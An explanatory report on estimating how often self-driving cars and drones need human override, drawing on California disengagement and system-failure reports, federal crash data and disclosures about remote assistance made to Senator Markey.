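# Estimating how often learned control systems need human override from disengagement and incident reports

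## Human override and the records that count it

A learned control system drives or flies a vehicle using, at least in part, models trained on data. Driverless taxis are the best-known example, and some drones also use such systems. The companies that test and run these vehicles have people ready to take over when the software performs badly, and some regulators require them to record the takeovers and the distance driven. Researchers use those records to judge how well the vehicles operate without human help.

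Someone who plans to field a learned control system will want to know how often a human will have to step in, because that determines how many people they must employ. Putting a safety driver in every car requires one person per car at all times on the road, whereas a remote support center can share a few people among many cars if calls are rare. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) estimated the savings from this sharing in *Beyond safety drivers*. They used the lowest takeover rate then on file in California, one per 11,000 miles, allowed ten minutes of a remote worker's time for each takeover, and assumed that driverless cars made up a tenth of American traffic. On those assumptions, one remote worker could replace about 14,840 ordinary drivers, and 103 could cover the New York metropolitan area at peak hours (122 if calls came in heavy bursts).

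If the real rate of calls for human help were a hundred times higher, the calculations would give very different results. Risk also depends on this rate, because each time a human really had to step in, the vehicle would otherwise have hit something, broken a rule or got stuck.

### Where the human stands

In a self-driving car, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that detects other road users, predicts where they will go, chooses a path and converts it into steering and braking. Some developers train a single model to do most of this. Others train models to recognize objects and write much of the remaining code by hand. Many drones hold altitude and follow a route with conventional autopilot code, and use trained models, if at all, for tasks like spotting obstacles or a landing place.

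An override is any act by which a human takes control from a learned control system or replaces its decision. How the human does this depends on where they are.

The simplest case of human override is a person in the driver's seat taking over. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the testing of self-driving cars in the state. Its *Order to Adopt*, the text of its 2026 rules, defines a test driver as someone in that seat who monitors both the road and the system and can take over at any time. The driver overrides the system by steering or braking.

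Under the same rules, a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time, while a remote assistant gives it information, advice or a new goal and leaves the driving to the software. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, whose *Remote Back Seat Operators* examines seven American operators, that its remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, uses no remote drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the vehicle's software sends a request to a remote agent and may use or reject the agent's answer. Such an answer is not an override, because the software keeps control throughout. The distinction is less clear when a remote assistant orders a vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop, which California also allows. If the software would otherwise have carried on, the assistant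 has replaced its decision.

The pilot of an unmanned aircraft sends commands over a radio or network link from a ground station, which can be anything from a handheld controller to a room full of screens. In the United States, the pilot can usually see the aircraft as well, because current federal rules require the pilot or a chain of observers to keep most commercial drones in sight for the whole flight unless the operator has a waiver (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Beyond Line of Sight*). A rule that would permit routine flights out of sight was still under federal review in early December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A pilot who cannot see the aircraft can override it only while the link holds, a limit that a driver in the seat does not face.

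### Which cars get into the records

Most of the cars in which people correct driving software never appear in the takeover records at all. The reason lies in a scale that regulators have borrowed from an engineering society. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, "partial driving automation," the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays fully engaged. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the entire task of driving within its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times for which its makers designed it. (For an aircraft, read airspace in place of roads.)

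California's takeover reports cover only systems at Level 3 and above, which excludes the Level 2 systems that carmakers have put into millions of vehicles. A driver who takes the wheel back in a Level 2 car is using the product as intended, so there is no obvious event to log, and there may be nobody to log it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, collects crash reports for Level 2 cars, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that these cars are mostly privately owned and that a manufacturer may not hear even of a crash unless the owner contacts it.

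A car's automation level depends on what its makers intend, so an observer can't always tell the level by watching the car. SAE International assigns levels by the roles that the design gives the driver and the system, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the driver's role. California similarly counts a test car built to drive itself as autonomous even while a test driver supervises it. Two cars can therefore drive down the same street with software steering and a person supervising, but only one of them adds to the state's record.

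### From a count to a rate

A bare count of overrides means little until someone divides it by exposure, the amount of operation in which overrides could have occurred. Exposure can be miles, flight hours, flights or decisions. The calculation is

rate = number of events ÷ exposure.

If drivers in a hypothetical fleet of test cars take control 20 times in 100,000 miles, the override rate is 0.2 per 1,000 miles, or one override per 5,000 miles. Time is the more useful unit for staffing. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, 5,000 miles is 250 hours of driving, so with 100 such cars on the road at once, the company should expect an override somewhere in the fleet about every two and a half hours.

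Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) did the same division in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* for four companies that tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The events are disengagements, the state's term for the end of automated driving during a test. The last column is the inverse of the rate.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
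|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 | 12,099 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 | 8,303 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 | 4,439 |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 | 1,686 |

A newcomer with no mileage of its own might use one of these figures as a base rate, which is the frequency of an event in a comparable group, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The estimate depends on how comparable the group is. Cruise and Zoox tested in the center of San Francisco, a harder operating domain than most, so the streets may explain some of the sevenfold gap between Zoox and Waymo. The period matters too. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, used a single year's reports and got 5,205 miles per disengagement for Cruise, compared with 8,303 over two years. The California DMV cautions in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than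 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

Calculating a crash rate requires exposure data, but NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Its crash files are detailed but give only the numerators. A company may have more crashes than its rival just because it has more cars.

### Taken over, asked for help, needed override

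The 20 overrides in the invented fleet are a count of how often humans took over. People often use the same number for how often the system asked for help and how often it needed override, but the three can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Suppose that the invented cars also have a link to a remote desk, and that over the same 100,000 miles their software sent 300 requests for help to the desk or the driver. A little advice was enough for 294 of the requests, and the driver took the wheel in the other 6. Drivers made the remaining 14 overrides without being asked. The request rate is then 3 per 1,000 miles, fifteen times the override rate. A company that staffed its desk based on the override rate would have one-fifteenth of the staff it needed.

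Daw and colleagues make this substitution. They define disengagements as "the times at which an autonomous vehicle needs human help," which treats all three quantities as one, and use them as the stream of calls reaching a remote center. They multiply the disengagement rate per mile by the miles the fleet drives each hour to get the number of calls per hour, then multiply that by the time each call takes to get the average number of workers busy. The arithmetic is sound, but the disengagement rate is a problematic input.

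Waymo's figures show how far off a staffing estimate based on disengagements can be. In February 2026 its 3,000 vehicles were driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. At one call per 11,000 miles, the rate Hampshire and colleagues used, they would make roughly two calls an hour. At ten minutes each, those calls would occupy one person for about a third of the time, but Waymo had about 70 agents on duty. The comparison is rough because those 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency crews, any such desk needs spare capacity for busy periods, and Hampshire and colleagues described their estimates as a lower bound, since several workers might share one call. Nobody can calculate the number of requests from the number of agents either, because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often their remote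 staff step in. But spare capacity is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly two hundredfold. More likely, a driverless car requests help in many situations where a test driver would have had no reason to touch the wheel.

Whether an override was needed is a harder question, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. An override was needed if a stated bad outcome, such as a collision, a traffic violation or a stranded vehicle, would have followed without it. Test drivers are supposed to act early, and many of their takeovers prevent nothing. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules gives this as one reason for dropping the old disengagement count, which included precautionary and routine interventions along with real failures. If engineers reviewed the 20 overrides in the invented fleet and concluded that only 4 prevented a bad outcome, the rate of needed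 overrides would fall to 0.04 per 1,000 miles, or one per 25,000 miles.

That is still not the rate at which the system needed override, because humans sometimes fail to intervene when they should. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hampshire and colleagues report that the car's lidar first sensed her 6 seconds before the impact, but the safety driver was not watching the road. An override was clearly needed, but none came in time to be counted. If the invented fleet had one such missed override, whether or not it caused a crash, the number of times it needed an override rises from 4 to 5, or one per 20,000 miles. So a fleet with a single, accurate log has an override rate of one per 5,000 miles, a request rate of one per 333 and a rate of need of one per 20,000. A planner can use the request and override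 rates together to decide staffing, and the rate of need to judge how dangerous it would be to remove the human.

### Why cars and drones

Many learned systems work under human supervision, but their owners seldom publish how often the supervisors stepped in, let alone how many chances they had to do so. Self-driving cars are an exception because California has required annual takeover reports since 2014 and publishes them with the mileage. Companies with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025. Accidents and failures in aviation have been counted against flight hours for much longer. Operators of unmanned aircraft do the same, and some of their results are public.

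Neither set of records was designed for studying machine learning, and a reader can rarely tell from an entry whether a trained model was at fault. California defines an automated driving system by what it does, regardless of how it was built. The state's new system failure category includes a malfunction of the driving software "and/or other vehicle system," so it can cover both a broken sensor and a misread pedestrian. The older reports do describe the cause of each disengagement, and Hong and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2014–2015 reports in which software problems and limitations were the most common cause. But "software" includes both trained models and hand-written rules. Hong and colleagues treat the disengagement rate as a proxy for the reliability of the AI in the car, but the rate also depends on the hardware and on how readily the person in the seat takes over.

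## What driving records count: disengagements, system failures and crashes

For more than a decade, California's annual disengagement reports were the main public source on how often humans took over from driving software. The state ended them in April 2026 and now asks for narrower reports. Someone estimating a base rate therefore has a discontinued series and a new one that is only a few months old and counts different events.

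### The old disengagement rule

The California Code of Regulations, in the section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as "a deactivation of the autonomous mode." In a car with a test driver, a deactivation counted only when a failure of the autonomous technology was detected or when safe operation required the driver to "disengage the autonomous mode and take immediate manual control of the vehicle." In a driverless car, it counted only when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required switching the technology off.

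The word "required" is hard to apply. A driver who brakes because a cyclist ahead looks unsteady may be preventing a crash or may just be nervous. The rule left the company to decide which, without giving it a test to use.

California DMV, which enforced the rule, later described it more broadly than its text. In its reasons for the 2026 rules, the agency wrote that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions." Under that description, switching the software off to go to lunch counted as a disengagement, though the code's wording did not require companies to report it. Two companies that read the rule differently could therefore have filed very different counts for the same driving.

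Every company with a permit to test on public roads, whether or not its cars carried a driver, had to file a report by January 1 each year for the twelve months to November 30. A company's first report ran from the date of its permit to November 30 of the following year, so it could cover almost two years. A rate based on that report needs the miles from the same period.

For each disengagement, the company stated what kind of road the car was on, whether the car could operate without a driver and whether it had one at the time. It also stated whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger ended the automated driving, and described the cause in language a non-technical person could follow. Separately, it listed the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month, which served as the measure of exposure.

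The descriptions of causes were less informative than regulators intended. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, pooled the reports for 2023 and found 6,584 disengagements but only 312 different descriptions, so each description appeared about 21 times on average. Most companies had their own templates, and a reader could probably tell which company had filed an entry more easily than what had happened on the road.

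The last annual release came out on February 20, 2026 and covered December 2024 to November 2025. The California DMV was right to warn against using the reports to compare companies, because the rule left so much to each company's judgment.

The statewide total of more than 9 million test miles includes driverless miles, which need to be separated out before calculating how often test drivers took over. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, lists 4.192 million of those miles, nearly half, as driverless testing, with nobody in the driver's seat to take over. If test drivers made most of the takeovers, dividing by all 9 million miles would give about half their actual override rate.

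The release also left out private roads, testing in other states, simulation and, most importantly, all driving under deployment permits, which companies need in order to charge for rides. According to the Assembly's briefing, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Most of those passenger miles were presumably driven under a deployment permit and so never entered the disengagement reports, which covered a smaller share of a company's driving as its commercial service grew.

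### Who switched the software off, and why

Researchers began to analyze the reports as soon as the first batch appeared. The most consistent finding in Ward's summary of their work is that humans, rather than the software, started most disengagements. A study of reports up to 2020 found that test drivers started 80% of disengagements, either as a precaution or because a maneuver made them uncomfortable. Another study, of reports up to 2019, found that software-initiated disengagements became rarer as companies accumulated miles, while driver-initiated ones remained frequent.

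Ward takes the second result as evidence that people still do not trust the technology. That may be so, but companies also instruct test drivers to intervene early, and even a driver who trusts the car completely should do so. Either way, the disengagement count mainly reflected human judgments about the software. It is a much weaker measure of how often the software itself detected a problem.

Dixit and colleagues studied the first reports, from September 2014 to November 2015, and found that drivers who trusted the car less intervened faster. They also found a strong correlation between miles driven and the number of accidents. This correlation is compatible with the later finding that software-initiated disengagements declined with experience, though Ward sees a conflict between them. More driving produces more accidents in total even when the rate per mile is constant or falling, and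 accidents and disengagements are different events.

Favarò and colleagues extended the data to January 2017 and counted one accident for every 178 disengagements. This ratio does not show how many takeovers were unnecessary, because a takeover may have prevented an accident. The researchers also criticized the wording and structure of California's rule for making the reports less clear and useful than they could have been.

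Using reports up to November 2018, Boggs and colleagues found that cars were less likely to disengage on streets and roads than on freeways and interstates. Ward suggests that this is because busy city streets gave the software fewer unforeseen problems. The difference could also arise because drivers have less time to wait before taking over at freeway speed, or because the companies that tested on freeways may not have been the ones that tested downtown. Boggs and colleagues attributed disengagements to hardware and software discrepancies, planning errors, the surroundings and other road users.

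For 2023, Ward used a statistical model to find topics in the 312 descriptions, sorted the descriptions into eight clusters and named each cluster by hand. The largest cluster covered 3,566 disengagements in which the car's decisions departed from expected safe behavior. In 1,926 of them, or 29% of the year's total, the software had wrongly predicted what would happen around the car and planned a poor path as a result.

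The 29% may largely reflect how one or two companies word their reports, because a stock sentence that a busy company uses hundreds of times dominates the statewide total. But the figure still suggests that a large share of takeovers came from poor decisions by software that had not broken down, and these are the hardest takeovers to classify under the new rules.

### What replaced the disengagement report

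California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on April 28, 2026. Under them, companies report system failures, hard braking, immobilizations and miles instead of disengagements. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, explains who files which reports.

| Report | What it counts | Who files | How often |
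|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a test driver or fallback user because of a malfunction or degradation | Companies testing with a driver; companies with Level 3 cars in deployment | Monthly in testing, quarterly in deployment |
| Braking events | Hard braking by the software on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | All testing companies | Monthly |
| Immobilizations | Stops in a travel lane that a driverless car cannot resolve without manual intervention | Companies testing without a driver; companies with Level 4 or 5 cars in deployment | Monthly in testing, quarterly in deployment |
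| Miles traveled | Distance driven in autonomous mode | All testing and deployed fleets | Monthly in testing, quarterly in deployment |

The system failure report is the closest successor to the disengagement report. The California DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction in the software or elsewhere in the vehicle that keeps the software from driving reliably on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited." The report includes a failure during testing if the test driver took over in response.

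Under the new rule, companies must report these failures even if a simulation predicts that the car would not have crashed. Engineers can run such a simulation after a takeover by reconstructing the scene on a computer and letting the software keep driving.

Each entry gives the date, the time, the cause and the coordinates to four decimal places. The coordinates locate the event to within about 11 meters north to south, which is far more precise than "street" or "freeway." However, the rule does not require entries to record who initiated the takeover, so they could not support the finding that drivers started 80% of takeovers. It also does not require the vehicle's identification number, which the old files contained. Without that number, a researcher cannot tell whether ten failures happened in ten cars or in one.

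A braking event is reportable if the vehicle brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared (roughly half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour). The company reports what object the software was reacting to, and can choose "no recognized object." Sudden braking with nothing in the way matters because the driver behind does not expect it. The Assembly's briefing cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

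No human takes part in a braking event, so it is not an override. It could still be useful for estimating how well the software drives, because it depends on instruments rather than on someone's opinion of what safety required. The main gap is that braking events on city streets with limits of 25 or 30 miles per hour are not counted.

The mileage reports separate testing with a driver from driverless testing, so the two should no longer be mixed as they were in the old series' 9-million-mile figure. The reports also cover cars in commercial service. Since July 1, 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when an automated vehicle appears to break a traffic law, so someone outside the company decides whether the event belongs in the record. The company has to pass the notice to the agency within 72 hours.

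The monthly reports began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly ones were due by September 30. The sections of the rules that create these reports do not require the agency to publish them and set no publication date. A full year of monthly data cannot exist before late August 2027, so until then any rate based on a whole year of takeovers in California has to come from the old series.

### The argument over dropping disengagements

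Companies had objected to the disengagement count for years. In February 2020, FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) relayed a Reuters report that developers considered the count neither a relevant nor an accurate measure of technical progress. California DMV's April 2025 proposal still had a section on disengagements, but the agency removed it after companies commented that these events often happen for discretionary or routine reasons. The companies also argued that disengagements had the weakest connection with safety of the measures under discussion.

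Two companies with identical software can report very different numbers of disengagements. If one tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and the other tells them to wait until a collision looks likely, the first will report far more. If the public takes a high count as a sign of bad software, the reporting rule punishes the company that tests more safely.

One argument for continuing to count disengagements is that the public would otherwise see less of how the cars perform. In 2018 the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog said, in a statement carried by Automotive Testing Technology International, that crash and disengagement reports gave people "a window into the state of self-driving technology." The group used the 2017 reports to argue that the cars still needed a human driver. That argument required only evidence that test drivers were still taking over, not a precise comparison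 between companies.

The system failure reports that replaced the disengagement count also depend on the company's own judgment. Companies used to decide whether safety required a takeover. They now decide whether the system malfunctioned, which is no easier for an outsider to check. They also have a reason to prefer a low number of failures, because a company applying to expand its driverless testing must list its system failures from the previous year.

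The state legislature tried to keep disengagement reporting and expand it. Assembly Bill 3061, introduced by Assemblymember Matt Haney, would have required reports of collisions and disengagements from July 31, 2025. According to the bill's text on LegiScan, companies would have had to report the coordinates of each disengagement and who initiated it. Companies that tested or deployed automated vehicles would also have filed quarterly summaries of miles, immobilizations and traffic citations. From January 2028, the agency would have had to publish reports within 90 days of receiving them.

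The bill passed the Senate 31 to 7 on August 27, 2024, and the Assembly 65 to 4 the next day, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 27. In his message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), he supported the bill's intent but called its timeline infeasible, and he pointed to the agency's draft rules as a way to address many of the same concerns. The final rules covered immobilizations, mileage and traffic violations but not disengagements. Because of the veto, the bill's deadline for publication never took effect.

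### Five hard cases

Applying both definitions to the same events shows how they differ in practice. The answers below are based on a literal reading of the two rules, which the agency has some room to interpret differently.

| Event | Old disengagement rule | New system failure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary takeover: the driver brakes for an unsteady cyclist while the software is already slowing down | Only if the company judges that safety required it | No |
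| Planned test: an engineer switches the software off at the end of a planned run | No under the code; yes under the agency's later description | No |
| Sensor fault: the lidar fails and the driver takes over | Yes | Yes |
| Ambulance: the driver hears a siren and pulls over by hand | Yes, if safety required immediate control | Only if a malfunction kept the software from coping |
| Bad lane choice: with every part working, the software enters a turn-only lane and the driver steers out | Yes, if the lane choice was unsafe | Probably not |

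Only the sensor fault clearly counts under both rules, and even that can depend on whether the driver takes over. If the lidar failed and the software parked the car safely by itself, the old rule would have counted the event as long as the failure switched off the autonomous mode. The new rule requires companies to report all such failures, but the agency has explained that this means only those in which a test driver took over. The records may therefore omit faults that the car handles safely without the driver.

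It is unclear whether a takeover counts when the driver pulls over for an ambulance. The new form lists "other emergencies" among the causes a company can select, which suggests that the agency expects some takeovers of this kind. But the definition still requires a malfunction, and a driver who pulls over early can't know whether the software would have done the same.

The bad lane choice matters most for learned systems. A disk drive failure is clearly a malfunction, but when a trained model detects the road correctly, predicts the traffic wrongly and picks a bad lane, the software has run exactly as its developers built it. One company might call this degraded driving and report it as a software issue, while another might report nothing. If no company reported it, the kind of event behind 29% of Ward's 2023 disengagements would disappear from the record, although the cars would still be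 making the same mistakes.

### Why the old and new series cannot be joined

A hypothetical fleet drives 100,000 miles a year with a person in the driver's seat. In both 2025 and 2027, its drivers take control 50 times: 30 as a precaution, 10 because the software made a bad decision and 10 because of a fault. For 2025, the company reads the old rule broadly and reports 50 disengagements, or 0.5 per 1,000 miles. For 2027, it reads the new rule narrowly and reports 10 system failures, or 0.1 per 1,000 miles. A chart joining the two figures would show a fivefold improvement even though the fleet had not changed.

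The factor of five is right only for this fleet, so dividing the old numbers by five would not solve the problem. A company with very cautious drivers might need a factor of 20, and one with unreliable sensors might need a factor close to 1. Finding the factor would require applying both definitions to the same miles, which no public filing does.

The two series leave a gap of almost nine months in which no regular report covers takeovers during testing. The last disengagement report covered driving up to November 30, 2025. The next would have been due in January 2027, but the duty to file it ended in April 2026. Monthly reporting of system failures started on August 26, 2026.

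A researcher could try to use the old descriptions to mark which disengagements would count as system failures today, but there are only 312 descriptions for 6,584 events. Ward cites a group that tried something similar with the reports up to 2022, hoping to turn disengagements into virtual test scenarios. The group found the entries very repetitive and often not detailed enough to reconstruct what had happened.

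It is safest to treat the old and new series as measures of different things, neither of which is the rate at which the system needed override. The old series approximates how often test drivers took over when they or their employers thought safety was at stake, so it is the better starting point for estimating an override rate. The new series should come closer to how often equipment and software fail with a driver on board.

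### Crash reports

Crash records cover cars that the takeover reports leave out, including driverless taxis in commercial service and, for more serious crashes, Level 2 cars. NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, covers crashes in which the automated system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. It reports less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

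The 30-second window matters because people and software often give up control just before an impact. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the Assembly's briefing, small rounding errors had caused its driving system to shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier. A rule that counted only crashes in which the software was driving at the moment of impact would have missed this one, even though the software caused it by shutting down.

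In two samples of California crashes, roughly one crash in six happened during or right after this kind of handover. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020) examined 114 California reports from October 2014 to June 2019 and found that 18 of the crashes happened while control was passing from the software to the driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined 145 San Francisco crashes from December 2019 to November 2022 and found 26 in which the driver was in control but the software had disengaged right before the crash.

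The San Francisco study suggests counting those 26 crashes against the software, on the grounds that the technology was the underlying cause. This doesn't work as a general rule, because a test driver may also take over when another motorist runs a red light, and then neither the software nor the takeover caused the crash. The number of crashes shortly after a disengagement is therefore an upper limit on how often a driver took over because of a software error but failed to prevent a crash. Finding the actual number requires reading the reports.

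Researchers can't always read the full crash report, because the federal order lets a company ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the narrative of the crash. The remaining data can still be detailed. *AVOID* (2023), a dataset of automated-vehicle incidents, has separate fields for contact or damage at the front, rear, left and right of each vehicle. A researcher may therefore know where two cars touched without knowing what maneuver the software had planned.

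California has required companies to submit the complete federal report since April 2026, so the state receives the narrative even when the public federal file omits it. But under DMV rules, a company may mark passages as confidential business information and submit a redacted copy, which is the version the state may release.

Anyone counting crashes from the raw filings also has to check for duplicates, because the California DMV asks for a five-day report, an update and a monthly report on the same crash. The state's crash counts from before and after its switch to the federal reporting thresholds are also not directly comparable. The former rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, covered any collision in testing that damaged property or hurt someone, and gave companies ten days to report it. Under the federal thresholds, minor collisions could drop out of the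 count even though they still happen.

The national crash totals are easy to misread because they don't include mileage. The California State Assembly briefing of June 2026 reports 927 crashes in the previous twelve months. It counts 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas since federal collection began in 2021. California has also had much of the driving, so it is not necessarily the most dangerous of the three states for these cars. Only 218 crashes since 2021 involved an injury, which was minor in 183 cases and serious in seven, and two people died.

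California's mileage data make it possible to calculate crash rates for testing there. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) used 168 crash reports from 2014 to 2019 and found 15 crashes per million test miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise, compared with about 4.4 for American passenger cars in 2018. The comparison with ordinary cars is unfair to both companies because they had to report every collision that caused any damage, while many human drivers don't report minor damage. The gap between the companies partly reflects where they drove, as it does with disengagements.

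The same study found that 62% of the crashes were rear-end collisions and that in 35% the automated car was yielding to another road user before the crash. The largest recent study, *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Reports* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It used a ChatGPT model to turn the forms and narratives into a structured dataset covering October 2014 to March 2026. Rear-end crashes involving a stopped automated car were the largest group (266 cases, or 27.4%), followed by sideways conflicts at intersections (18.6%) and conflicts over lane changes or merging (16.1%).

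A human driver could have done little about many of the crashes in the largest group. Taking over from the software does not help when another motorist rear-ends a car that has stopped for good reason. The number of crashes is therefore a poor substitute for the number of missed overrides, even when every crash is recorded.

To identify the crashes that a driver could have prevented, an analyst needs to know how the vehicles moved and reacted in the last few seconds before the crash. The reports are weakest on these details. Alam and colleagues scored how reliably the reports captured each kind of information, and the average was 0.97 for the broad outline of a crash but only 0.48 for the finer details of how the road users interacted.

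## Remote assistance and stops in driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat who could disengage its software. When the software can't handle a situation, a remote worker or someone who walks up to the car helps, and takeover records include very little of this help. Companies, senators and reporters discuss how often humans "intervene" in these cars, but they use the word for at least five different events.

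### Five kinds of human help

| Event | What happens | Override? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The software sends a question or an alert to a remote desk | No |
| Answered request | An agent replies before the software has settled the matter itself | No |
| Advice that changes the plan | The software adopts a lane, path or go-ahead that it would not otherwise have chosen | No, as long as the software can reject it |
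| Remote driving | A distant human steers, brakes or accelerates the car | Yes |
| Physical retrieval | Someone gets in and drives the car away, or tows it | Yes |

These events can differ widely in number. Suppose a driverless fleet covers 100,000 miles and sends 1,000 requests for remote assistance. The software resolves 800 itself, and agents answer the other 200. Fifty of those answers change a car's plan, and staff have to retrieve two cars in person. The company could report that humans step in every 100, 500, 2,000 or 50,000 miles, depending on which event it counted.

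Most operators limit their remote staff to giving advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey's inquiry that Aurora's driverless trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. According to Tesla's reply, its staff can also move a car a short distance forward or back, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, the company had never used it outside training.

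*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate category for commands that are neither advice nor driving, such as ordering a safe stop or remotely switching off the driving system. Some researchers call this category "remote intervention." Both commands are overrides.

The person who retrieves a car may not work for the company. In early 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until a police officer moved it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the officer took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute, while talking to Waymo, to disengage the software and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The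 officer's action was much like a test driver's takeover, but it would not appear in any test driver's log.

### One request, step by step

The steps below come from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and its letter to Senator Markey. Suppose a Waymo taxi approaches a construction site where the cones are in an unusual pattern. The software sends remote staff a question about which lane the cones close. While it waits for a reply, it stays in control of the car and keeps using the car's sensors to work out the answer.

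The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

Waymo wrote that its software resolves "a vast majority" of its requests for remote assistance before an agent answers. The average answer takes only seconds, so many requests probably come from brief hesitations, such as those that end when cones come into clearer view or a truck ahead moves off.

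If the question is still open, the agent replies. The reply may be a yes or no, the name of a closed lane, a lane to use or, in the most complex situations, a path for the car to consider. The software compares the suggestion with current conditions and can reject or delay it. In one case Waymo filmed, the software delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed merging again, and the car merged.

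The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car in the fleet. If neither the software nor the agent can get a stopped car moving, roadside staff retrieve it.

The number of requests is a poor guide to how well the software drives, and a cautious system that sends many requests may be safer than one that sends few. The count includes checks on whether a car is empty or clean, which are unrelated to driving, and questions sent when the software could confidently have continued without help. SAE International's definition of remote assistance, which Shi and colleagues quote, covers only situations that the driving system "cannot manage," so some of Waymo's requests fall outside it.

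Requests also depend on the software detecting its own uncertainty. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars, so if the software misjudges a scene without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request, and no agent corrects the mistake.

Even a prompt request for remote assistance would come too late to prevent many crashes, and Waymo does not intend remote assistance for that purpose. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a nine-year-old who had run into the road between stopped vehicles in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the remote agent became involved after the impact, called 911, and later gave the car directions to the curb.

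### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies how often their cars requested remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions led to human input that changed the driving plan. Multiplying the two figures would have given the rate at which human input changed the plan, but no company provided either one.

Companies most often cited trade secrecy as their reason for not disclosing how often they used remote assistance. Waymo argued that the figures would reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors. Nuro added that operational details could create security and privacy problems. Tesla did not answer the question and referred generally to trade secrets. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies."

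May Mobility also claimed confidentiality and argued that figures on remote assistance could mislead. It said that its technology was changing so fast that past results would not indicate future ones, and that companies had no standard way of measuring assistance. Waymo similarly argued that the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how well its software performs.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office replied in its report that companies making bold safety claims should give the public this information, and that frequent human help would undermine their claims about autonomy. Markey has since asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

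May Mobility is right that the companies' numbers are not comparable today, since one company might count every request and another only changes of plan. But a regulator could fix that by publishing a definition, and companies could date their figures and update them as the technology changes. Waymo also has a point, because its software sends requests it could do without, so frequent requests would not prove Markey's claim that the cars still rely heavily on humans. The share of sessions that changed the plan, which he also asked for, would be better evidence.

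The request rate affects how many agents a company needs. Waymo told the senator that it tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough agents. It also wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but it did not give the numbers, so nobody outside the company can check this.

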